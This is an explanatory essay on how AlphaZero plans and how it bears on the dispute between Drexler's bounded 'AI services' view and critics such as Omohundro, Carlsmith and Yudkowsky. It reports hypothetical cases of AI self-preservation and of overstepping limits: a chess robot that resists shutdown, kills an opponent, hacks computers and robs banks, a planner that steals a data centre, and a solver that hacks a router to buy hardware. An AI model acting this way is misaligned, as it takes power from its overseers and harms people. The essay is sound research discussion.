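# What superhuman game-playing AI shows about safe, bounded planners: the dispute over AI services and tool AI

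## AlphaZero and the question it raises about advanced AI

In December 2017, DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. In all three games it beat the strongest programs of the day, which were already better than the best human players. Looking ahead is a large part of playing these games well, so AlphaZero is a clear case of a machine that plans better than people do, though it has only ever played games.

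People who study the long-term risks of AI have drawn opposite lessons from AlphaZero, though their dispute is older than the program. Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, cites AlphaZero as an example of superhuman ability in a single field and holds that developers can supply such ability as separate services. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, is the best known of the critics who answer that planning becomes dangerous in the open world, which a board game leaves out.

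### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Earlier chess programs relied heavily on human advice. Stockfish, which won a leading computer championship in 2016, scored positions by adding up hand-picked features, such as the value of the pieces, king safety and pawn structure. It searched tens of millions of positions a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that starts with only the rules of the game, a neural network and a search method.

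AlphaZero relies heavily on the rules of the game, which let it calculate exactly which position follows from any move, whether the game is over, and who has won. It also chooses from a fixed list of actions. In chess the list has 4,672 entries, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero before choosing. In Go the list has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing.

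The neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers inside it. It takes in a position, s, and outputs a pair, which DeepMind's team write as (p, v) = f(s). Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and serves as a guess at which moves deserve attention. The number v estimates how the game will end for the player to move, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

AlphaZero plays better than its network would alone because it also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step of a continuation, the program favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to high values so far, and moves that it has not yet tried often. When a continuation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move that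 led there. In training, the program ran 800 of these simulations before each move. In a match, it plays the move that it tried most often during the search.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues; final version in *Science*, December 2018) traces one such search, from a game against Stockfish in which AlphaZero was about to make its thirtieth move. The paper shows the tree of continuations at intervals from a hundred simulations up to a million. The search examined one pawn move, c6, closely, but AlphaZero played another, d5. This is planning in an ordinary sense, because the program worked out where each move was likely to lead and chose the one with the better prospects.

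The network learns from the games themselves. It begins with random numbers, so its first games are close to random play. The program chooses the moves for both sides by search, plays to the end, and records the result, z. It then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's forecast v was far from the actual result z. The second is large when its move probabilities p differ from π, the preferences the search reached by looking ahead. The last term only keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large. Because the search looks further ahead than the network does on its own, each round of training gives the next search a better starting point. Training uses no human games and no goal beyond the result of the game in progress.

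### What it achieved

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, and that the chess copy overtook Stockfish after four hours. These times are short, but 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating practice games in parallel. In matches, the program used a single machine with four of these chips.

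AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned only Go. (The 2018 paper supersedes the figures in the 2017 preprint, which include 100-game matches and 34 hours of training for Go.) AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but chose them much better. Silver and colleagues found that it came out ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

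All of these opponents were machines, so the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman also rests on earlier programs' wins against people. Nobody in the dispute questions this step. Programs had beaten the human world champion at chess in 1997 and the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, and the best shogi programs had recently begun to defeat human champions too. AlphaZero's breadth was new. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong, in games that differ a good deal. Shogi has around 10⁷¹ possible positions to chess's 10⁴⁷, and in Go nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb.

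### The argument about dangerous planners

For this dispute, a planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting and ranking their outcomes. AlphaZero fits this definition because it predicts outcomes with the rules of the game and ranks them with its value estimate, v. Writers on AI risk often speak of consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions for the outcomes one expects from them.

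Here, an agent is a system that plans towards goals and acts on the world itself, without a person deciding in between. Drexler (2018), in his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, admits that the term has no sharp definition, but he would count a self-driving car. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a looser test, asking only whether a system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of its world. He lists AlphaGo and AlphaZero among the systems that already do.

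The worry about planners is that almost any goal gives them a reason to gather resources and to keep people from stopping them, even though no one asked them to do either. A planner with a good model of the world compares plans by how well they serve its goal. Plans that leave it with more money, computing power or influence will often score well, because these are useful for nearly everything. Plans in which somebody switches it off halfway will usually score badly, because it could not finish the job. The thesis that many different final goals favour the same subgoals, such as survival and resources, is called instrumental convergence.

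A small version of this appears in chess, where it is just good play. DeepMind trained AlphaZero only on the results of games, yet Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of its games, found that it kept its own pieces as mobile as possible and restricted its opponent's. Mobility helps in most positions, so a program that plays for the result comes to play for mobility as well. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero will also give up pieces early for an advantage much later, which suggests that it treats material only as a means.

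Carlsmith explains why the same habit would matter elsewhere. A capable planner with the wrong objective might work against the people trying to correct it, which separates this risk from the usual harm done by faulty machinery. Leaking nuclear waste, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. He thinks the risk requires more than planning. The system must also outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, science or persuasion, and it must have what he calls strategic awareness. This means its model of the world is good enough to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computers or tried to prevent its own shutdown. He notes that AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

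His full argument has six premises: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build systems with all these properties; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive to use; (4) some of the unsafe ones will seek power in damaging ways; (5) the damage will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be a catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of all six coming true by 2070 at roughly 5%, though he called the figure highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. His conclusion depends on all six premises, and AlphaZero bears on only some of them.

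The orthogonality thesis, proposed by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. People worried about AI use it to argue against the comforting idea that a very clever machine would see for itself what is worth wanting. Drexler accepts the thesis but concludes from it that a very clever machine can just as well have a modest goal.

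An open world is an environment whose relevant facts and possible actions nobody has fully listed in advance, and which includes the AI system and the people who operate it. Chess is nearly the opposite. The position contains everything that matters to the game, the list of legal moves is complete, and the game includes neither the computer running AlphaZero nor the engineer who can shut it down.

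### The people in the dispute

The argument over whether useful AI must consist of agents first became prominent in 2012, five years before AlphaZero. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the Singularity Institute, the small organisation where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute had overlooked tool AI, which works out and displays information or plans but leaves a person to decide and act. His main example was Google Maps, which proposes a route but does not drive the car. He believed that practically all existing software could run this way, including the chess engine Rybka. Yudkowsky had posted a reply by September 2012.

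Drexler took a different approach to the question, looking at how companies actually make and use AI. In his 2018 talk he described AI systems as performing tasks for people "in bounded time with bounded resources", and gave AlphaZero as a piecemeal example of superintelligence, confined to Go. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report with the same title as the talk, develops the idea into a model called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. An AI service is a system that does a task for a client within such limits. In the CAIS model, general capability comes from many services, including the service of developing new ones, and does not require a single all-purpose agent. The model depends heavily on the idea of a bounded task, meaning one with a limited scope, duration and budget, after which the system pursues no further goal.

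Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* in January 2019. He called the ideas important but said he was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Carlsmith also framed some of his definitions partly in answer to Drexler, pointing out, for instance, that many components that do not plan could together form a system that does.

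In September 2021 Ngo took a position closer to Drexler's in a long online conversation with Yudkowsky. It was the first in a series that ran into November, which MIRI (2021) later collected. Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that were much better than humans at understanding the world but much less like agents, such as a system trained only to prove mathematical theorems. Yudkowsky replied that solving hard problems of this sort means searching for something that scores well when one works out its results, so the abilities Ngo hoped to separate were more tightly linked than they looked. In notes written later that month, Ngo observed that chess had once seemed the height of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it was nearly useless for anything else.

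AlphaZero also changed Yudkowsky's views, though on a different point. In the transcript of his discussion with Ngo, he said he had "shifted a lot over events like Alpha Zero" on how much AI would advance before it began to improve itself rapidly. He did not conclude that powerful planners would be safe.

Both sides agree that AlphaZero plans better than any human player and has not tried to acquire more computers or stop anyone from ending a game. More than one explanation fits these facts. AlphaZero may stay within its task because the task is bounded, in which case engineers could give equally bounded tasks to much more capable systems. Or it may do so because it models only the board, and a planner that has to deal with laboratories, markets or armies will need a broader model. The question is whether AlphaZero shows that planning ability can stay narrow in systems that act outside games.

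## A narrow subject is not the same as a bounded goal

People who call AlphaZero bounded may mean that it models only a board, that it can only make moves, that its goal is limited to the result of the current game, or that it has a fixed amount of time and computing power for each decision. A planner can have one of these limits without the others. Some of the oldest stories about dangerous AI concern a machine whose only goals are about chess, but which is dangerous because it lacks some of these limits.

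### Four limits on a planner

In decision theory, a planner chooses the action a, out of a set A, that makes this quantity largest:

E[U | a, M]

M is the planner's model, which gives the probability of each outcome if the planner takes action a. U is a number that measures how good each outcome is, and E is the expected value, the average of U over all the outcomes, weighted by their probability. A limit on M restricts what the planner can foresee, a limit on A restricts what it can do, and a limit on U restricts what it has any reason to bring about. Time and computing power, which do not appear in the expression, determine how many actions the planner can compare, and how far ahead it can follow each one, before it has to choose.

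AlphaZero has tight limits on all four. Its model consists of the rules of the game and the network's estimates. In chess, as Silver and colleagues describe it, the network receives the positions of the pieces over the last eight steps, any repetitions, the side to move, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. It does not receive the clock, the opponent's identity or any information about the computer running the program.

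The set of actions for chess is just as simple. Each of its 4,672 entries pairs one of the 64 squares with one of 73 ways to move a piece from that square, and none of them is an action like buying a processor or sending a message.

AlphaZero evaluates moves by whether they lead to a loss, a draw or a win in the current game. A quick win scores the same as a slow one, and later games don't affect the score. In training, DeepMind's engineers also cut off chess and shogi games that ran too long and scored them as draws.

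The engineers also set how long AlphaZero could think. In training, it ran 800 simulations before each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess and 200 in Go. In the 2017 matches, it had one minute per move and could not think during its opponent's turn. More thinking time made it stronger, so extra computers would have helped it win. But it could not represent that fact, and no move in the game could get it more computers.

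A system can have a wide subject and still have a bounded goal. Drexler gives the example of machine translation, where a very good system would need to know about sport, molecular biology and human motives. Its model could cover almost every subject, but it would only turn one piece of text into another, with no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given. The chess machines in the older thought experiments differ on both counts, since they have a narrow subject and a goal with no natural end.

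### The chess player as the dangerous case

Drexler traces one of these thought experiments to a conversation around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky remarked that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could lead to an enormous subgoal, such as turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Although the goal concerns a single game, the words "best possible" leave it unbounded. Nobody can search every line of play in chess, so a bigger machine might always find a better move, and the goal doesn't define any level of play as good enough.

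The AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed the idea in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which he presented at a conference that March. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he says that unless its designers were very careful, even a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

Omohundro's argument starts by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal. A fuller version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), gives the robot a utility function (the U in the expression above) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot then compares possible futures. A future in which somebody unplugs it scores very badly because it wins no more games, so the robot has a reason to prevent that. If it expects the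 same person to keep trying, it has a reason to kill that person, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

By the same comparison, the robot has reasons to break into computers for processing power and to rob banks, since money would buy chess books and tutors. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro later summarized the main point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he argued that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on if being turned off means playing no chess.

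The robot and AlphaZero share a subject and very little else.

| Limit | AlphaZero | Omohundro's chess robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the model covers | The board and the rules | The board, its own hardware, people, banks and other computers |
| What it can do | Make a legal move | Act in the world and rewrite its own software |
| What it values | The result of this game | As many wins as possible |
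| Time and computing power | Engineers fix them | The robot can get more |

Omohundro saw that the exact form of the chess robot's goal matters. The robot will have an internal counter of games won, and if its goal is to maximize that counter, it can raise the number directly without playing chess. He proposed defining the goal by what people want to happen in the world. This keeps the robot playing chess but doesn't limit how many wins it seeks.

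In *AI prediction case study 5*, Kaj Sotala, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and a co-author split the argument into a weak claim, that an AI of an ordinary design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain, since each step makes the machine better at its original goal. The strong claim needs extra assumptions. People, for instance, are intelligent and have goals, yet many turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. An AI might also see a risk in remaking itself as a strict maximiser, because it could lose things it valued but had failed to write into its utility function.

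The strong form of instrumental convergence is still in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity needs this strong form, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Drexler objects more specifically that Bostrom's statement of the thesis covers "a wide range" of goals, not all goals, and that Bostrom's discussion suggests the goals must concern the future. For example, a system that only has to translate one sentence gains nothing from surviving until next year.

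Omohundro also allows for an exception: a system acts on these drives unless something explicitly contradicts them. Designers can therefore prevent this behavior, but they have to build in something that does so. His robot is dangerous because its designers gave it a broad model of the world, freedom to act and a goal of winning as many games as possible, and thought it was safe because the subject was chess.

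### Why computing power alone would not do it

There is a good argument that no amount of computing power would make AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that learned only Go, turn the world into computers, as the machine in Minsky's story does, to find better moves. Its play does improve with more computation, but its network learns to approximate the results of its own tree search, and that search follows only the rules of Go. More computation therefore brings its play closer to perfect Go, not to whatever moves would lead people to give it a bigger machine.

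The argument holds even if such moves exist. Suppose a strange sequence of Go moves would fascinate a spectator so much that he bought DeepMind another thousand processors. The program could play the sequence, since every move in it is legal. But the program's model does not include the spectator, and its search could rate the moves only by their effect on the game. Training would not accidentally reward the sequence either, because the rules alone determine who wins a practice game.

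This reasoning depends on the program having no model of the outside world or of itself. A request for the best move in a given tree of continuations is harmless. The same request is no longer harmless if the system's model also includes a man in the next room who hates computers and will switch it off before it answers. Nor is it harmless if the model includes the facts that more computing power would improve the answer and that people would try to stop the system from getting any. In both cases the system has still been asked only for a Go move, but its model now covers more than the game.

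In *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. However much computing power the program has, it cannot pursue that goal by leaving the space, because the goal does not apply to anything outside it. The post also denies that present programs have goals at all, though it is willing to speak as if they did.

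The post also concedes that if designers extend the search space beyond chess, the program can be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. It compares this to teaching chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and says nobody should be surprised if the drone kills its opponent. The post treats the extension as begging the question, which is a fair reply to the claim that ordinary chess programs are dangerous. But the concession makes a chess program's safety depend on its search space, and the designers of a system that handles money or writes software cannot exclude the outside world from its search space.

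### A worked example

A small calculation shows how both sides can be right about the machines they have in mind. Suppose a planner in the middle of a game will win with probability 0.90 if it plays on, and with probability 0.95 if it first acquires more computers. Let U be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so the expected value of U for each action is the probability of winning.

| Planner | Plays on | Acquires computers first | Choice |
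|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only moves on the board | 0.90 | Not available | Plays on |
| Also considers acquiring computers | 0.90 | 0.95 | Acquires computers |
| Considers both, with a cost of 0.06 for acquiring | 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89 | Plays on |

The planner in the top row, like AlphaZero, cannot choose to acquire computers, because it never compares that action with the others. Making the planner faster or smarter would improve its estimate of 0.90 but would not add an option. If the planner could order computers but its model did not connect them with winning, it would predict 0.90 either way and have no reason to order them.

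In the middle row, which illustrates Minsky's point on a small scale, the planner acquires the computers only because they raise its chance of winning a board game by 0.05. This requires neither malice nor a will to survive.

The planner in the bottom row has all the knowledge and abilities of the one above it. It plays on because the cost exceeds the gain, as any cost above 0.05 would. Drexler relies on costs and time limits of this kind in his case for bounded services. With a less demanding goal, a smaller cost would be enough. If the client accepted any plan that wins at least nine times in ten, both plans would earn full marks, and even the smallest cost would make the planner play on.

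The choice in the bottom row reverses, however, if the planner's goal is total wins over two games, the computers help in both, and the 0.06 deduction for acquiring them applies only once. Playing on then scores 1.80, while acquiring computers scores 1.90 − 0.06 = 1.84. Over a hundred games, the scores are 90 and 94.94. A fixed deduction can restrain a planner whose goal ends soon, but Omohundro's robot has the goal of winning as many games as possible, with no last game, so its gains from the computers will eventually exceed the deduction.

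The penalty must also apply every time the planner takes the action. If the planner finds a way to get the computers that avoids the penalty half the time, the expected penalty drops to 0.03 and the plan scores 0.92, so the planner chooses it again. How well designers can foresee such workarounds depends on facts about the real world that a board game leaves out.

A goal can also include a time limit. Reinforcement learning researchers have proposed a design in which a human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave, so the system has received every reward it will get before it can affect the outside world. It would therefore have no reason to change that world, even if it could understand it perfectly.

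AlphaZero cannot show whether a limit like this would work on its own, because AlphaZero has all four limits at once. Testing that would require a planner with a wide model and a bounded goal.

### Solving a problem and changing the world

Much of the disagreement is over whether a search inside a computer could turn into a search for ways to change the world. In *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Joar Skalse (2019) argues that writers on AI safety often conflate the two because they use the word “optimizer” for both. The word can mean a solver that runs an algorithm to find the best answer to a mathematical problem, or something that acts to push its surroundings in a particular direction, as people do.

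Searching for a solution and steering the environment are separate abilities, and a system can have one without the other. A linear programming solver searches for the largest value of a simple formula under a set of constraints. If somebody connected its output to a robot arm at random, the arm would not push the world in any particular direction. A very simple learning agent, which only looks up in a table which action has worked best, steers its environment without any internal search.

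Skalse mainly criticizes a passage on tool AI in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software sophisticated enough to manage its own search for a solution, deciding where to look and how to use its computing power. He suggests that such software might find a plan that begins with getting more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse thinks Bostrom leaves this step unexplained. Software that manages its own computation well is a powerful solver, but it doesn't follow that it selects its outputs for their effect on the world.

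AlphaZero fits both descriptions, because its tree search is a solver and it steers a game towards a win. Skalse allows for this case, saying that a learning agent steers only within the environment it runs in. AlphaZero's environment is the game, so it doesn't steer anything outside the game.

Several readers of the post doubted that the edge is real. One argued that every algorithm runs on a physical computer, which is part of the world, so every solver is really a steering system behind guardrails that can fail. This reader called Skalse's distinction Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the theory behind this worry. It contrasts agents that can model their environment in every detail and don't need to think about themselves with agents that have to reason about themselves as physical systems made of parts. AlphaZero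 is close to the first kind, and any system that manages its own hardware is closer to the second.

Skalse had expected the objection and answered it by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs extremely fast with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two are clearly different, and the first, which is harmless, may be the better solver. Another reader added that every computer changes its surroundings a little by running, but that steering them means bringing about a particular state. Skalse accepted that the boundary might not hold in a given system and thought people should examine each case.

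One reader described how a solver could end up acting on the outside world with no goal beyond speed. The solver looks for the program that will produce its answer soonest, then runs it. One candidate might make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, reach a nearby router, break into a bank account, and order faster hardware. If that would produce the answer soonest, the solver would choose it, even though nobody asked for a machine that acts on the world. The same reader suggested scoring programs by a fixed formula that estimates their running time, as computer scientists do on paper, instead of by how soon the answer actually arrives, so that new hardware would not improve a program's score.

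Training is a more ordinary way for a solver to become a system that steers. Even if the solver never rewrites itself, engineers who keep adjusting the network towards whatever performs best may have a solver early on and a system that steers later. Skalse agreed. The post aims to distinguish the two ideas, and it does not argue that a solver can never become a system that steers.

A program that has knowledge of the world is harder to classify. Suppose somebody wrote the workings of the whole world into a logical formula and asked a very powerful program to find the actions that would achieve some goal. The program would still only be solving a formula, and it could do so by blindly searching every possibility. Yet its answer would be a plan for changing the world, and one reader thought this made it look like the second kind of optimizer. Another reader asked whether this was still true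 if the program only found the plan and did not carry it out. The first reader was then inclined to call it a mere solver again.

The objection from usefulness is the most compatible with Skalse's view and may matter the most in practice. On this objection, a pure solver can be safe, but the most valuable systems will need too broad a model of the world to stay safe. A system that designs a cure for cancer should also check whether the cure is agonising, ruinously expensive or bad for the patient's mind, which requires a broad model of human life. The broader the model, the more likely it is to include the system itself and the people who might switch it off before it finishes. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system producing such plans would behave like a system that steers, but did not think this contradicted the distinction between the two.

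## Drexler's argument that superhuman planning can be a bounded service

Drexler argues that a system can know as much about the world as its work requires and still have no goal beyond finishing the job, and that developers can get superhuman planning by combining many such systems. A system that designs cancer treatments, for example, would need a broad model of the world, but Drexler does not accept that such a model is enough to make a system dangerous. AlphaZero plays only a small part in this argument.

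### AlphaZero and machine translation

When asked after his 2018 talk for concrete examples of the path to superintelligent services, Drexler said there were already many piecemeal ones, and that "AlphaZero is superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go". He also mentioned Atari video games, speech transcription, and programs that design neural networks better than human specialists do. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings that govern training would need human judgment, but DeepMind then published a method that did it better than people. Drexler was arguing that AI was overtaking people one task at a time, including in AI research, and did not offer AlphaZero as proof that superhuman planners are safe.

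Drexler writes even less about games in the 2019 report. In section 4, he lists "beating Go masters" among the things AI services already do, along with translating languages, steering cars and recognising faces. He relies much more on machine translation, which he had described in the talk as a model case of superintelligence without agency.

A translation system maps one string of characters to another. Its knowledge could become superhumanly broad without its task growing. Go cannot illustrate this, because a Go program needs knowledge only of Go.

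Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018 as a series of loosely connected documents, and his argument about bounded planning is spread across them. The argument has five main premises.

| Premise | Sections of the report | Evidence from AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Any level of intelligence can serve a bounded task | 6, 19 | A clear example |
| Survival and resources are worth pursuing as subgoals only for goals of indefinite scope and duration | 19 | Very little, because its model leaves out everything beyond the game |
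| Optimising for a bounded task, with a price on resources, removes planning that does not serve the task | 8 | None, because it never had such planning to remove |
| Broad knowledge of the world does not bring broad goals | 21 | None, because it knows only a board |
| Design and strategy divide into bounded tasks, with people choosing between options | 26, 27, 28 | None in favour, and a little against |

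### High intelligence and small tasks

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few reasonable consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people therefore expect any very capable system to push the world in some direction. Drexler points out that the conditions are very easy to meet. A system meets them if it does nothing, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so has no chance to be inconsistent. The theorem also does not require the utility function to cover the whole world. A translation system's function could cover only the sentence it is translating.

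Together with the orthogonality thesis, this makes the premise hard to deny as a claim about what is possible. AlphaZero supports it well, since it plays better than any human and its goal covers a single game. But even if bounded systems are possible, developers who train for high ability may not get one.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a doubt about Drexler's argument in his Slate Star Codex review of the report. Developers who want a system that can reason about a complicated world might train it in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo practised against itself. This training would look a little like the evolution that produced humans, and it might give the system drives like those of an agent. If agents turn out to be easier to produce this way than services, developers may build them first, perhaps without noticing.

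In section 7, Drexler accepts that general intelligence may require open-ended, human-like learning, but he denies that human-like goals would follow. He argues that curiosity and imitation can teach a system an unlimited range of skills, but that people don't get their life goals from learning skills. He attributes the expectation of human-like goals to unstated assumptions from biology, such as evolution under competition and learning from one individual's experience. He adds that if training produced a troublesome agent, developers could use its abilities to build a more compact system without the dangerous knowledge and goals.

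Drexler also says that this kind of learning brings special risks, because it prepares a system to act among people. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included keeping conversations going as long as possible. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both his expectation and Alexander's worry, so which of them is right depends on what training methods produce.

### When subgoals pay

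Bostrom lists five subgoals that serve many different goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Drexler argues in section 19 that these subgoals are worth pursuing only when a goal has indefinite scope and duration.

Drexler argues that providing AI services also consists of bounded tasks, such as asking users what they want, choosing and configuring a system, supplying it with computing power, checking its work and upgrading it. Each task has an end and a budget. Improving a translation system is a separate task from translating, so the system has no reason to improve itself. A development service can improve it when developers ask.

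Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a summary of Drexler's report that became one of the main places where people debated the report. He notes an important exception, which is that a bounded service will still pursue these subgoals if they help with the task before its time limit.

A simple calculation shows how far the exception reaches. Suppose a new data centre would take d days to set up and would then add b units of value a day to the task, at a total cost of c. If the task ends in T days, a planner that cares only about the task should get the data centre when

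b × (T − d) > c

A translation ends within seconds, before the data centre could open, so the planner has no use for it even if it is free. A drug research programme might run for five years, or 1,825 days. If the data centre takes 60 days to set up and then adds one unit a day, it is worth 1,765 units, and the planner should get it at any lower cost. This is fine if the planner asks the client to buy it. But if stealing it costs less and nothing in the planner's goal counts against theft, the planner has the same reason to steal it.

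Ngo asked Shah whether a service would seize far more resources if it realised that it could do so and that this would help it do its bounded task better. A service that would do this seems unsafe, but one that wouldn't is not maximising its own utility function. Shah answered that it would, but hoped that no service could seize large amounts of resources and put them to good use within its time limit. That hope is reasonable for a translation system, but much less secure for a service that runs a research programme or a company for several years. AlphaZero can't show whether a time limit would prevent this, because its narrow model would keep it from seizing outside resources however long its goal lasted.

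Drexler expects Bostrom's subgoals to appear in an economy of AI services as a whole. For example, self-driving cars avoid crashes, companies protect their software from tampering, and competition improves the technology. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. They arise from many local incentives, without a planner, and he thinks attributing them to the will of a single agent is like saying the world economy has a will.

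### Whether optimisation makes a system safer

Drexler argues in section 8 that optimising a system harder for a bounded task can make it less dangerous, whereas many writers on AI risk assume that harder optimisation makes a system more dangerous. Engineers who optimise a machine for one job take out whatever doesn't serve it, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. He expects the same of AI systems. Knowledge and planning that do not help with the task use up memory and computing time, so developers who penalise that use will end up with systems that lack such knowledge and planning.

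The price need not be the market price. Developers can set it as high as they like in order to shape the system, and they can also charge for unwanted effects on people. In effect, they would select the system with the highest value of

Q − λR − μH

Here Q is the quality of the work, R is the resources used, H is the harm to people, and λ and μ are the weights on R and H. If both weights are large, stronger optimisation produces a system that wastes less and does less harm.

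H is hard to measure because developers cannot penalize a side effect that nobody has foreseen. Drexler proposes training a separate model on the large record of human opinion in news, history, fiction and law to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. A planning system could then use this model to check each proposed action. He recalled that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had remarked at an earlier talk that the usual stories assume "superintelligence without common sense".

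Shah objects that the argument from optimisation covers what a system learns in training, whereas people mostly worry about systems that keep learning or planning once they are in use. Developers can reward a system for finding good plans without seeing, during training, the plan it will find later. AlphaZero also makes new plans in use, but the rules of the game, rather than optimisation during training, limit those plans to moves on the board.

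One reader of the summary thought that further training could make AlphaZero far better at Go without leading it to break out into the physical world to seek computing power. Even if some sequence of moves could exploit a flaw in the software, the reader argued, the program would probably find one that crashed it long before one that let it escape. The reader then asked how far developers could loosen the bounds on a task before a system stopped focusing on it, and how general a system they could build by combining focused ones.

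Shah answered that competence requires practice. A system would have to attempt an escape several times before it became good at escaping, and training would discourage the first clumsy attempts because they would not help with its task. Another reader, Donald Hobson, thought that a system with this weakness would not be very intelligent or useful. He argued that people can often see that a good plan exists and carry it out at the first attempt. He also brought up AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which would play perfect chess as soon as it knew the rules. Shah replied that nobody has any idea how to build something like AIXI.

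Shah is right about AIXI, but Hobson's objection also applies to less extreme systems, as long as they can plan well in situations they have not practised. That ability is much of what a client would want from a superhuman planner.

### Broad knowledge without broad goals

One way to keep an AI system safe is to restrict what it learns, and AlphaZero learns only about its game. Drexler argues in section 21 that there are other ways. His example is Google's translation system, which Google trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. Researchers then trained nearly the same design to handle twelve language pairs at once, using no more parameters than a model for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar patterns inside the model, which had apparently learned to represent meaning independently of language.

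Later versions were hundreds of times larger, with separate parts that specialised in different kinds of text. Drexler expects future systems to add history, molecular biology and mathematics in the same way. None of this changes the task. He thinks many other tasks could follow this pattern, from driving cars to planning a city's transport, but says it is an open question how many would.

The translation example shows that a system can have extensive knowledge of the world without having goals for it, but a translation system does not plan how to change anything outside its text. AlphaZero plans, but it has almost no knowledge of the world. Critics worry about systems that combine planning with extensive knowledge of the world, and neither example does this.

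In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander gave two reasons why the combination may be hard to avoid. First, some problems, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people manage them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Second, thinking about a hard problem involves choosing how to investigate it, including which books to read, whom to ask and which part to tackle first. AI systems had so far done well without making such choices as an agent would, but Alexander wondered whether systems that could make them would eventually outperform the rest.

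Drexler agrees that people will want systems that have broad models of the world and learn as they go, and he still counts them as services. This makes his position harder to refute but less informative. Ngo worried that the term "service" makes sense for current products but becomes fuzzy for much more powerful ones. If a service can understand the world, learn while operating and draw up national strategy, then calling a system a service no longer shows that it is safe.

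### Dividing up design and strategy

Drexler's main example of planning in the real world is engineering design. Section 26 describes how a superhuman design service might work:

1. One component talks with the clients and turns their wishes into an informal description of what they want.
2. Another turns the description into technical specifications, going back to the clients when something is unclear.
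3. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications.
4. The system stores useful designs in a library for later projects.
5. People, with help from other AI systems, compare the results and decide what to build.

Human engineers already organise their work roughly this way. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about a particular state of the world. Human oversight also needn't slow the process down, since finding out what the client wants is part of designing anything.

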